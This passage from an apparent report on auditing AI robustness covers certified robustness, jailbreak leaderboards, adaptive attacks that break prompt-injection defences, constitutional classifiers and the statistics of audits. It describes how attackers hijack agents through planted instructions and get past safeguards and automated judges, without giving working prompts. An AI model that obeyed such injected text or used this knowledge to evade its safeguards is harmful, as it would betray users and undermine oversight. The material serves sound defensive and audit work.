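Smoothing can do better at larger distances if a small chance of error is acceptable. At a Euclidean radius of 1 on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues already reported a certified accuracy of about 37% in 2019, while Hu and colleagues reached 22.4% with a deterministic guarantee.

The number of weights is a poor guide to whether a program can verify a network. One of the competition's tests uses networks from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. In early work, checking a single property took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 questions with a limit of about two minutes per question. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, also answered 20 of 21 questions about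 image-generating networks with up to 68 million weights. It could do so because those networks have only five inputs and the questions allowed each input to vary slightly.

Photographs are harder because thousands of values can change at once. On two CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 cases, given 100 seconds for each. The designers of this test had removed the images that a quick method could certify, so the share settled would be higher over all images. The program settled 38 of 60 cases from the networks in the first three rows of the table and their wider or narrower versions. Those 60 were chosen to include many hard cases. The largest network in the competition had 138 million weights, but some of the questions about it allowed only one pixel to change.

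### Errors in the proofs

A certificate also depends on the program that computes it. In the competition's main section, α,β-CROWN gave 3,164 correct answers and one that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such answers, and an unfinished newcomer had 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. The second-place program had none, although its developers built it in two months, mostly by directing an AI coding assistant.

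These counts can miss false proofs. The correct answer to most of the questions is unknown, so the organisers can usually reject a claimed proof only if another program finds a valid counterexample. To address this, some tests contain hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks have trouble finding. Rounding can also cause errors, because the mathematics is based on exact arithmetic, which computers only approximate. Ladner and colleagues found that answers very close to a decision boundary can depend on the software that runs the network. They want future programs to produce proofs that others can check, which would also let an auditor rely less on the developer's choice of program.

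### Do certificates make a model secure?

Even a faultless certificate may be less useful than it sounds. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that certificates may offer more "security theater" than security. Their case has three main premises:

1. A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same near an input, but not that the label is right. They imagine a classifier that gives every input the same label with a probability of 0.75. Smoothing would certify all of its answers, and most of them would be wrong.
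2. An input that someone has already attacked can get a certificate. If an attacker pushes a picture of a horse far enough into the region that the classifier labels "dog", the nearest label change may be some distance away, and the program will certify "dog".
3. In use, nobody has the correct labels. Researchers can count only the certificates with correct labels because their test images come with answers, but a deployed classifier receives images without them.

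Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate on an incoming image does not reveal whether someone has tampered with it. Their premises are sound. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) even uses the second one, measuring the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the radius within which the wrong label is certified. Attacked images may tend to have smaller radii, since they often lie close to a decision boundary, but Cullen and colleagues point out that no theory supports using radius to test for tampering.

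They add that certificates can help an attacker. An attacker who sees a radius of 0.64 knows that no smaller change will work and can begin the search further out. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people who already have trusted access to the model.

The best reply is that if the classifier labels the original image correctly and has a certificate for it with radius r, an attacker who makes a change smaller than r cannot alter the label. Cullen and colleagues accept this. Certified accuracy is therefore informative even when deployed images have no labels and the operator does not know which ones the classifier gets right. If future images resemble the test images, a classifier with a certified accuracy of 66% at 2/255 should label at least about 66% of them correctly, whatever an attacker does within that limit.

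The guarantee also applies when the certified image is one an attacker has already altered, because distance is the same in both directions. If an incoming image has a certified radius of 0.5 and the attacker changed it by less than 0.5, the original lies inside the certified region, so the classifier gives both images the same label. If the certified label is wrong, then either the attacker changed the image by at least 0.5 or the classifier already mislabeled the original.

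How much the criticism matters then depends on the attacker. If the attacker can make only small changes, the certificate's guarantee holds. But the radii in the table are small, and many real attackers can crop, rotate or replace an image. The operator cannot tell from the certificate which kind of attacker sent the image, so it would be a mistake to treat "certified" as a sign that an input is safe.

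### What happens when a developer retrains the model

A certificate applies to one set of weights, and developers retrain models regularly. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) found that a new model trained in the same way may not keep roughly the same certified accuracy.

Researchers trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. They stopped training each network when its accuracy reached 99.4%. They then used α,β-CROWN to try to certify the same 100 images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image. They repeated the experiment with networks that detect frost in images of the surface of Mars.

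| Images | Max-norm budget | Standard deviation of clean accuracy | Average certified | Standard deviation of certified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 0.057 points | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| Digits | 0.007 | 0.057 points | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| Digits | 0.008 | 0.057 points | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 0.198 points | 67.5% | 4.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 0.198 points | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

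At a budget of 0.007, digit networks with almost identical accuracy typically ranged from about 25% to 83% certified. A developer who measured only accuracy after retraining would not notice such a change.

Le and Cao also checked whether networks that did well on half of the images did well on the other half. The correlation was at least 0.966 for digits but as low as 0.311 for Mars frost. Choosing the best of ten networks may therefore help little on new images. But each half contained only 50 images, so chance alone could explain much of the weak correlation.

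Le and Cao compared these figures with 11 papers that claimed progress in certified robustness. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, and none of the papers reported confidence intervals. Le and Cao consider such improvements unconvincing, but the comparison is not quite fair. They used ordinary training, whereas those papers mostly train networks to be easy to certify, which may make the results more consistent. They also picked budgets at which the average falls from high to low, where differences between networks are easiest to see. Since an image counts as uncertified when time runs out, some of the variation may also come from how hard the networks were to analyse.

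Results from ten seeds and two small datasets cannot establish how large the variation is in general, but they show that it is not always small. An auditor should tie any statement about certified accuracy to a specific version of the model and require the developer to repeat the verification after retraining. If the developer trained several versions and chose the one with the most certificates, the proofs for those test images remain valid, but certified accuracy may be lower on other images. The auditor should therefore measure it again on images that were not used to choose the model.

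### Where certificates are already useful

Certificates work best for small networks with few inputs, especially if engineers can state in advance what the output should be. One of the competition's tests, from the aerospace company Collins, uses networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last and have at most 262,000 weights. Some of the properties require the estimate to lie in a certain range whenever the sensor readings lie in certain ranges. Seven programs settled all 62 questions about these networks.

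A proof of such a rule avoids most of the objections of Cullen and colleagues because the rule defines acceptable behaviour for every reading in the range, so the proof does not depend on the label of any particular input. Another test covers networks that act as safety checks for control systems with two to six state variables. The programs have to prove a property for every state within the system's bounds, and three of them settled all 12 questions.

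Proofs about camera movement cover a much narrower range. One test, based on indoor robots, checks whether a classifier gives the same label when the camera moves slightly. Its example ranges are 0.01 millimetres for a shift and 0.00025 degrees for a rotation. A robot's camera moves much further than that in normal use, so even a complete set of proofs would be little evidence of how the robot copes with its surroundings.

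### Attempts to extend certificates to language

The competition's one language-based test, safeNLP, shows how much researchers have to simplify. The task is to recognise sentences of a certain kind, such as a user asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 weights then sorts the lists into two classes. The test's designers rewrote each sentence in several ways that should keep its meaning, and drew the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists. The programs have to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

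Such a proof covers the small network but not the language model in front of it. If a new paraphrase produces a list outside the box, the proof does not apply. The box can also contain points that correspond to no sentence, and covering them makes the proof harder but adds no protection.

Larger language models pose a further problem because they rely on attention, a mechanism that lets every part of a text influence how the model processes every other part. Hu and colleagues avoided attention in their own network because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control. The competition does include two image classifiers with attention, but their designers cut them down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights, and the questions allow changes of only 1/255. Smoothing would work with a model of any size, but the usual version adds small amounts of noise to numbers, and words can't be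 changed by small amounts in the same way. Some researchers have instead certified sequence classifiers against a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, which could cover a few typos in a message but not a jailbreak written from scratch.

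## Why language models are harder to define, defend and test

Someone testing an image classifier has a correct label for every image, a limit on how far the attacker may change it, and usually a gradient that leads towards errors. Chatbot testers have nothing as convenient. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that research on attacks and defences for large language models (LLMs) is therefore in a worse state than the earlier research on classifiers, and that another decade of it may achieve little. They give five main reasons: harm has no formal definition, attacks have no natural limit, text is hard to search automatically, automated judges make mistakes, and companies change hosted models without saying so.

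### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

When a classifier calls a cat a dog, a computer can detect the error by checking the label. But when a chatbot answers a question about explosives, someone has to decide whether the answer is specific enough to help and whether it would work. Early studies of jailbreaks avoided this judgment by searching the answer for certain phrases. Rando and colleagues note that even people struggle to judge such answers unless they are experts.

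With written criteria, people can judge fairly consistently whether a response is harmful. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, tested chatbots with 360 forbidden requests about weapons and cyberattacks. Team members judged a sample of the responses against a page of criteria, and two people independently labelled 120 of them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.80, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But the labellers did not check whether the instructions in a response would work. When outside specialists reviewed half of the requests, they partly disagreed about those on chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with legitimate ones.

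Testers also use different definitions of a universal jailbreak, which is one that works across a range of forbidden requests. Many studies count only universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues require success on at least 75% of 72 requests in one subject. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) require answers to all eight of their questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives. A jailbreak that answered six of the eight would meet a 75% standard but not theirs. An auditor who reads that a model has "no known universal jailbreak" therefore needs to know which definition the tester used.

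The premise is weaker for prompt injection. If hidden instructions on a web page are supposed to make a model send an email, the tester can check whether it did. Rando and colleagues accept this, but point out that the test needs a realistic imitation of the user's inbox, files and software, which is expensive to build.

### Attacks without a natural limit

A perturbation budget makes sense for images because the correct label depends on the original picture, and turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an attack. A chatbot should never give instructions for a nerve agent, whatever the user has typed, so there is no original text from which to measure a distance. But counting every input that produces harmful text as an attack would be too broad, since a user could paste in a harmful passage and ask the model to repeat it. Some attackers can also retrain the model or remove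 parts of it.

Testers can set a limit by convention. Timm and colleagues collected 67 known techniques and fixed rules for combining them, which allow more than 100 million attacks. They tested 1,500 of these. They left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, and they call the result a minimal standard that does not guarantee security. An auditor can state this threat model and another tester can repeat it. Unlike a budget of 8/255, it needs regular updates because attackers keep inventing new techniques.

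Some researchers see the lack of limits as a sign that the field has matured from toy problems to real ones. Rando and colleagues reply that researchers who cannot solve a narrow, well-defined problem have little hope of solving a vague one. They would like more work on artificial versions, such as jailbreaks of a fixed length, which would make results comparable. But the solutions might not work more broadly, since defending image classifiers against small perturbations did little to protect them from other attacks.

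### Searching through text

Gradients are a much poorer guide for attacks on text than for attacks on images, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but can't change a word by a small amount. One well-known gradient method makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries, to optimise only 20 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). Rando and colleagues write that people still find better attacks than such programs do. If so, a failed automated attack is weaker evidence of robustness for a chatbot than for an image classifier.

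This premise is weakening. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Searches that use language models also need far fewer queries than searches that use gradients, as the retests described below show.

### Automated judges

Large tests produce too many answers for people to read, so researchers have a language model judge them. Rando and colleagues list several ways this can go wrong. Some judges count any answer except a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. Attackers can fool judges, as they can any other model. If a developer's filter resembles the judge, the two will tend to miss the same harmful answers, and the defence will look nearly perfect.

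Timm and colleagues used a judge that scored each response on how far it complied, how relevant it was, and how much of the harmful information on a checklist it contained. They tested the judge on 600 responses that people had also labelled, and it agreed with the human labels 89.0% of the time. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the responses that were not jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were. These rates imply that the sample contained about 245 real jailbreaks, of which the judge missed about 58.

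The misses can matter a great deal when a study sets a pass mark. If a jailbreak works on 90% of requests and the judge misses 23.6% of its successes, the recorded rate is about 69%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. In biology the judge missed 33%, so even a jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 67%. Timm and colleagues found no universal biology jailbreak in the model Grok 4.5 among the attacks an expert had designed, but some of those attacks may have worked more often than recorded. The calculation assumes that misses are spread evenly, which is probably too pessimistic, since the same judge recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.3, an earlier version.

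The errors are unlikely to change the study's ranking of models, because the best and worst models differ so much. The errors matter more for a claim that a model has no universal jailbreaks.

### Models that change after the test

The most widely used language models run on their developers' computers, so a developer can change the model, or the filters around it, without telling anyone. Rando and colleagues argue that this makes it nearly impossible to reproduce results or compare defences, since two researchers who test a product a month apart may be testing different systems.

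This problem comes more from company policy than from the nature of language models. A developer could keep a fixed version for auditors and log every change to the filters. Updates also let the developer block a jailbreak soon after someone reports it. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, stay the same, so tests on them are easier to repeat. But their developers cannot repair the copies that people already have, and users can cheaply remove the training that makes such a model refuse.

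### Twelve defences under stronger attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, carried out the broadest retest of defences for language models. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, also co-wrote the position paper, so the two works are not independent. The team chose twelve defences of four kinds:

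| Kind | Idea | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Add instructions that keep the model on its task or tell it which text to trust | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO |
| Training | Train the model further on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign |
| Filtering | Have a second model screen inputs or outputs | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor |
| Secret knowledge | Run a hidden check that the attacker does not know about | Data Sentinel, MELON |

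RPO and Circuit Breakers are mainly defences against jailbreaks, and most of the others are for prompt injection. MELON, for example, runs an agent (a language model that can use other software) twice, first with the user's request and then with a harmless substitute. If the agent takes the same action both times, the user's request cannot be the reason, so MELON treats this as evidence that the material the agent read contained hidden instructions.

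Developers had mostly tested these defences with fixed collections of old attacks, or with general-purpose automated attacks that used little computing power. Nasr and colleagues used attacks that adapt to the defence. Three kinds were automated, based on gradients, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and search, and people devised the fourth. For each defence, the team picked the attacks it thought most likely to work.

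The attacker had access to the model's weights in some tests and only to its answers, sometimes with numerical scores, in others. The search attack on filters had access to the filter's confidence, and the attacker trained by reinforcement learning received a description of each defence. Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computing it takes to break. In their view, a defence that falls to a cluster of processors running for 24 hours does not offer the kind of security that cryptography provides.

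Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although most of their developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on a standard set of prompt injections, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues got past it in every case and made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about as well as without the defence. MELON failed 76% of the time against an attacker who did not know how it worked, and 95% of the time against one who did.

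These percentages are not comparable across all twelve defences. For Circuit Breakers, the figure is the share of harmful requests the model answered, while for MetaSecAlign it is the share of scenarios in which an agent took an action the attacker wanted. But seven of the defences faced the same search attack with the same models, on up to 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for agents. The table gives the results for two of the models. "Tasks done" is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, and the fixed attack is the one that comes with AgentDojo.

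| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks done | Fixed attack | Search attack | GPT-5 Mini: tasks done | Fixed attack | Search attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 76% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 75% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 77% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 61% | 0% | 56% |
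| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 66% | 0% | 71% |
| Protect AI Detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 42% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 54% | 0% | 49% |

A developer who relied on the fixed attack could have reported perfect security for GPT-5 Mini with or without any of these defences. PIGuard protected Gemini 2.5 Pro the most, but it also almost halved the share of ordinary tasks the model completed. GPT-5 Mini resisted the search attack better than the other models. Nasr and colleagues believe that an attack with a larger budget would overcome it too, but they did not test this.

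Successful attacks needed few queries. The median was between 13 and 46 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the defence, and between 38 and 110 against GPT-5 Mini. The search could make 800 queries per scenario but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

### People against automated search

For the human part of the study, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. They had to plant instructions that would make an agent act against its user. They could watch the agent work, but did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Participants beat all 40 challenges, with 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

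The search attack and the competition had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search had a single run. The search was about as effective as one skilled person. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

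In the published breakdown by defence, at most 2.4% of submissions against any defended GPT-5 model succeeded. This low rate per attempt can understate the risk, because an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. A report should therefore give the number of attempts along with the rate.

Many real attackers are weaker than the ones in this study. Someone who plants instructions on a web page usually cannot see how a stranger's agent responds, let alone the filter's confidence score. A defence that stops clumsy or opportunistic attacks still has value, as Nasr and colleagues say of filters. But an attacker can often buy the same product and practise on it in private. The study refutes claims of robustness against a capable, adaptive attacker, but it does not measure how often attacks on deployed agents succeed.

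### What has improved

The clearest progress has come from companies that put several safeguards around one model. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate models that screen users' prompts and the chatbot's answers. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules, and uses them to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

In the first large test, outsiders tried to get a model protected by classifiers to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports 183 active participants over two months. The research paper of the same name, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), estimates that they spent 4,720 hours on the test (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and reports that none of them found a universal jailbreak.

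Anthropic then opened a public challenge in February 2025. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part in one week and had more than 300,000 chats with the model. Four teams won a total of $55,000, and one of them passed all eight levels with a single universal jailbreak. The Decoder (2025) quotes an estimate of about 3,700 hours of work by the day before the challenge ended. The two tests took similar effort but had opposite results. The second was not an exact repeat, because the questions and rules differed, but its result is a reason not to read too much into the first.

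Cunningham and colleagues describe four generations of the system, and Anthropic had outsiders attack each one. In the table, a "serious weakness" is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Queries by attackers | Serious weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary requests refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
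| Each answer checked together with its question | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cheap check first, expensive check if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Same, with checks on the model's internal signals | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The newest system needs 3.5% of the computing power of the first and refuses one ordinary request in 2,000, so a developer can leave it on for everyone. The gain in security is less certain. Attackers found one serious weakness in 198,000 queries, but at the third system's rate they would have found about 1.7, so the result is not clear evidence of further improvement. The tests also used different protected models and partly different questions and rewards.

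The zero for the third system is also misleading by itself. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. The newest system withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of attack, less than half the estimate for the 2025 public challenge. Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, and they cover only one group of subjects.

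A successful jailbreak may make a model's answers worse. When two attacks evaded the oldest system, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. Developers should not count on this loss as a safeguard, because Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which it disappears as models become more capable.

### Hours and dollars to break a safeguard

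The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares how long an expert took to break two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes on the first system and more than seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long. The testers nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every system they had examined.

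Models were better protected against some kinds of misuse than others. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team of attackers, said in a talk summarised as *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours to break, compared with 10 minutes for those against other harmful content. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public competition, models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. The institute attributes most of the differences to how much work companies put into their safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the team still managed to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours.

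Timm and colleagues compared companies directly in the summer of 2026. They ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 that an expert had designed against each of four leading models:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
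| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | At least about $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | At least about $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results. It is a statistical lower limit for someone who already has FAR.AI's tools and uses its random search. The study excluded adaptive attacks, so the figure does not describe an attacker who adapts. GPT-5.6 Sol had passed a demanding fixed test, but a universal jailbreak still got it to help with cyberattacks, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, which one of the FAR.AI researchers co-wrote.

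### Costlier to break, but not robust

The evidence shows that attackers now need much more time, skill or money to break the best safeguards, but one successful attack within the threat model refutes a claim of robustness.

Making models harder to jailbreak is still useful. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts, and argues that strong safeguards on leading models give time to prepare before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. But most of the effort goes into finding a jailbreak, and someone who has found one can share it. The 10-minute result came from a weakness that was already public. The protection provided by the seven hours therefore depends on how quickly the company notices and blocks a working jailbreak. Attackers can also switch to a weaker model if it is capable enough for their purpose.

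Rando and colleagues anticipate the objection that newer models are harder to attack. They reply that companies have reduced average failures but have barely improved the worst case, which matters more as models become more dangerous. The results above support them if progress means worst-case robustness, but their paper's title overstates the problem if progress includes making attacks harder.

They also consider the argument that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than errors by image classifiers, because a chatbot only has to withhold certain information from everyone, while a classifier has to give the right answer for every picture. Constitutional classifiers benefit from this difference, because few ordinary users need detailed instructions for making weapons. But the same information can take many forms, and an attacker can split a dangerous request into questions that each look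 harmless. The approach is also harder to apply to cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often need the same knowledge.

A third reply is that layers of imperfect safeguards may reduce the risk enough. Rando and colleagues accept that layers protect users, but worry that outsiders can't properly test complicated, secret systems. An auditor with full access could address much of this problem by testing each layer separately as well as the whole system.

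### Limiting what an agent can do

A developer can defend an agent against prompt injection by building it so that untrusted text cannot choose its actions, instead of making the model recognise attacks. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such system, CaMeL. Nasr and colleagues group it with other designs that plan before acting.

Suppose that a user asks an agent to find the date of a meeting in an email and add it to the calendar. An ordinary agent reads the email and then decides what to do next, so instructions hidden in the email can influence the decision. A plan-first agent works differently:

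1. It reads only the user's request and writes a plan: open the email, extract the date, create a calendar entry.
2. It fixes the plan before it opens the email.
3. It carries out the plan, treating whatever it finds in the email as data to fill in the blanks.

If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's files, the agent does not forward them, because its plan has no step for doing so. This holds however cleverly the attacker words the instruction, and the model does not have to recognise the attack. Nasr and colleagues left such designs out of their search because the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios.

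The guarantee covers only the agent's choice of actions, so an attacker who controls the email can still supply a false date, which the agent will enter in the calendar. The consequences are worse if the email supplies a bank account number or the recipient of a confidential file. A developer can add rules about where such data may go, such as allowing the agent to send files only to addresses the user has typed, but the developer has to get those rules right. The guarantee also depends on the surrounding software enforcing the plan correctly, which an auditor can check by ordinary methods such as reading the code.

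Plan-first designs make an agent less flexible. If a user asks an agent to "do whatever my manager's email says", the plan depends on the email and can't be fixed in advance. The same applies to an agent that must read an error message before deciding how to repair a program. Nasr and colleagues write that plan-first designs suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce an agent's usefulness. They recommend testing these designs on tasks where the right action depends on what the agent reads, since the designs offer the least protection there.

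The design also does not help against jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so the attack is the request that the agent treats as trusted, and the harm is in the text that the model writes. Developers of chatbots with no access to other software still have to rely on training and filters.

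## What an auditor may conclude from a passed test

Suppose a developer claims that no user can get its chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, and an auditor tries 5,000 prompts. A single prompt that works disproves the claim, but 5,000 refusals don't prove it, because an untried prompt might work. Casper and colleagues note that no finite number of queries to a black-box system can guarantee how it will respond to other queries unless the auditor makes further assumptions. What an auditor may conclude from a passed test therefore depends on those assumptions and on how well the auditor can defend them.

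One successful attack refutes only a claim that allows no failures. The testable road-sign claim described earlier required correct labels on at least 60% of 5,000 images, so an attacker would have to fool the classifier on more than 2,000 of them to refute it. A language model's output is usually partly random, so a prompt that works once may fail the next time. How often the prompt works affects how serious the weakness is, but even one success in a hundred tries refutes a claim that it never works.

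### Bounding the average failure rate

The simplest assumption is random sampling. Suppose an auditor draws 300 inputs independently from a defined source, such as last month's traffic, and the system handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The auditor finds the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

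An auditor who runs 300 tests and sees no failures can conclude with 95% confidence that the system's failure rate is below about 1%. This means that a system with a higher failure rate would pass all 300 tests less than 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, n tests without a failure give a limit of about 3/n, so an auditor needs about 3,000 of them to get below 0.1% and about 3 million to get below one in a million. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

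The upper limit on the failure rate applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. If the auditor sampled ordinary traffic, the limit applies to how often ordinary users will meet a failure, but attackers do not choose their inputs from ordinary traffic. If the auditor sampled from a library of known jailbreaks, a passed test puts a limit on the average success rate of the attacks in that library, but not on the success rate of a new jailbreak.

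The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the auditor wrote ten paraphrases of each of 30 requests, and the paraphrases of a request always succeed or fail together. The auditor then has 30 independent tests instead of 300, and the limit is 9.5%.

Reports on attacks usually give an average too. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the standard attack success rate counts a success in full whether the attack needed one query or every query it was allowed. The paper proposes a score that discounts each success by the number of extra steps it took. This score distinguishes fast attacks from slow ones, but it combines how often an attack succeeds with how many steps it takes, so an attack that works at once on half of the requests could get the same score as a slower attack that works on all of them. A developer facing patient attackers should worry more about the slower one.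 An auditor learns more when the success rate and the number of steps are reported separately.

### What repetition does to a small failure rate

Attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1% and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
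| 5,000 | 99.3% |

The same system has a 74% chance of surviving 300 attempts. An auditor can therefore run an honest test and correctly report no failures, even though a persistent attacker is almost certain to break the system.

Real attempts are rarely independent in this simple sense. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on how randomness affects jailbreaks, assumes that each forbidden request has its own hidden probability of success, and that attempts are independent only once that probability is fixed. Suppose that one request in 100 succeeds 10% of the time and the other 99 never succeed. The average is still 0.1%, but the result now depends on how the attacker spends the attempts:

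- An attacker who picks a new request at random each time still has a 99.3% chance of a success in 5,000 attempts.
- An attacker who picks one request at random and keeps repeating it has only about a 1% chance, because 99 of the 100 requests are hopeless.
- An attacker who knows which request is weak has a 99% chance after just 44 attempts.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) also separates attacks on fresh random requests from repeated attacks on one request. It uses a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities, to describe how the success rate varies between requests. With parameters of 0.1 and 99.9, for example, the average success rate is again 0.1%, but 5,000 attempts on one randomly chosen request would produce at least one success only about a third of the time. The simple formula can therefore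 overstate the danger from an attacker with a single fixed goal. It badly understates the danger from an attacker who knows where the system is weak. Attackers also improve their chances by learning from their failures, while developers reduce those chances by blocking suspicious accounts.

Researchers also differ in how they count successes. *The Great Pretender* treats a request as broken only if every attempt on it succeeds, because it measures how reliable an attack is. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 99.9% of the time, but all ten succeed only 0.1% of the time. An auditor judging whether a model keeps dangerous information from its users should count even one success as a failure of the model, since an attacker needs the information only once.

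Heavy use can expose rare failures even without an attacker. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures the probability that a given query produces an undesired response, and finds that much of the risk often comes from the few queries where this probability is highest. The 99th percentile of these probabilities is roughly the highest a developer might see among 100 queries, and the 99.99th percentile is roughly the highest among 10,000. A developer who tests 100 queries and then serves millions should expect some to be much worse than any in the test. The paper studies how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries, which could let an auditor estimate the risk at a larger scale. This estimate assumes that the trend continues and that future queries resemble the tested ones. The second assumption fails when an attacker searches for the worst query.

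### A test for auditors who search

An auditor who samples inputs at random mostly tests ones that the model handles well. Many auditors instead test more inputs where failures have appeared and stop when they think they have seen enough. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to their results, because the inputs no longer come from a fixed distribution. Ordinary significance tests are also invalid, because an auditor who recalculates the result after every input and stops as soon as it looks significant will eventually report a failure even in a sound model.

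Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, developed a method that stays valid when auditors work this way. It uses two hypotheses:

- **The model's hypothesis:** the model reaches a required accuracy in every subgroup that makes up at least a set share of all inputs.
- **The auditor's hypothesis:** within a set budget of tests, the auditor's search will settle on subgroups where the model falls short.

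If the evidence contradicts the model's hypothesis, the auditor has found a failure. If it contradicts the auditor's hypothesis, the model has passed this audit. The audit can also end without enough evidence against either hypothesis.

The method measures evidence as winnings from a series of bets. Suppose the required accuracy is 85%. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money, picks a subgroup that looks weak, and bets that accuracy there is only 70%. Each wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.30 ÷ 0.15 = 2, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.70 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.82. If the true accuracy is exactly 85%, the average multiplier is

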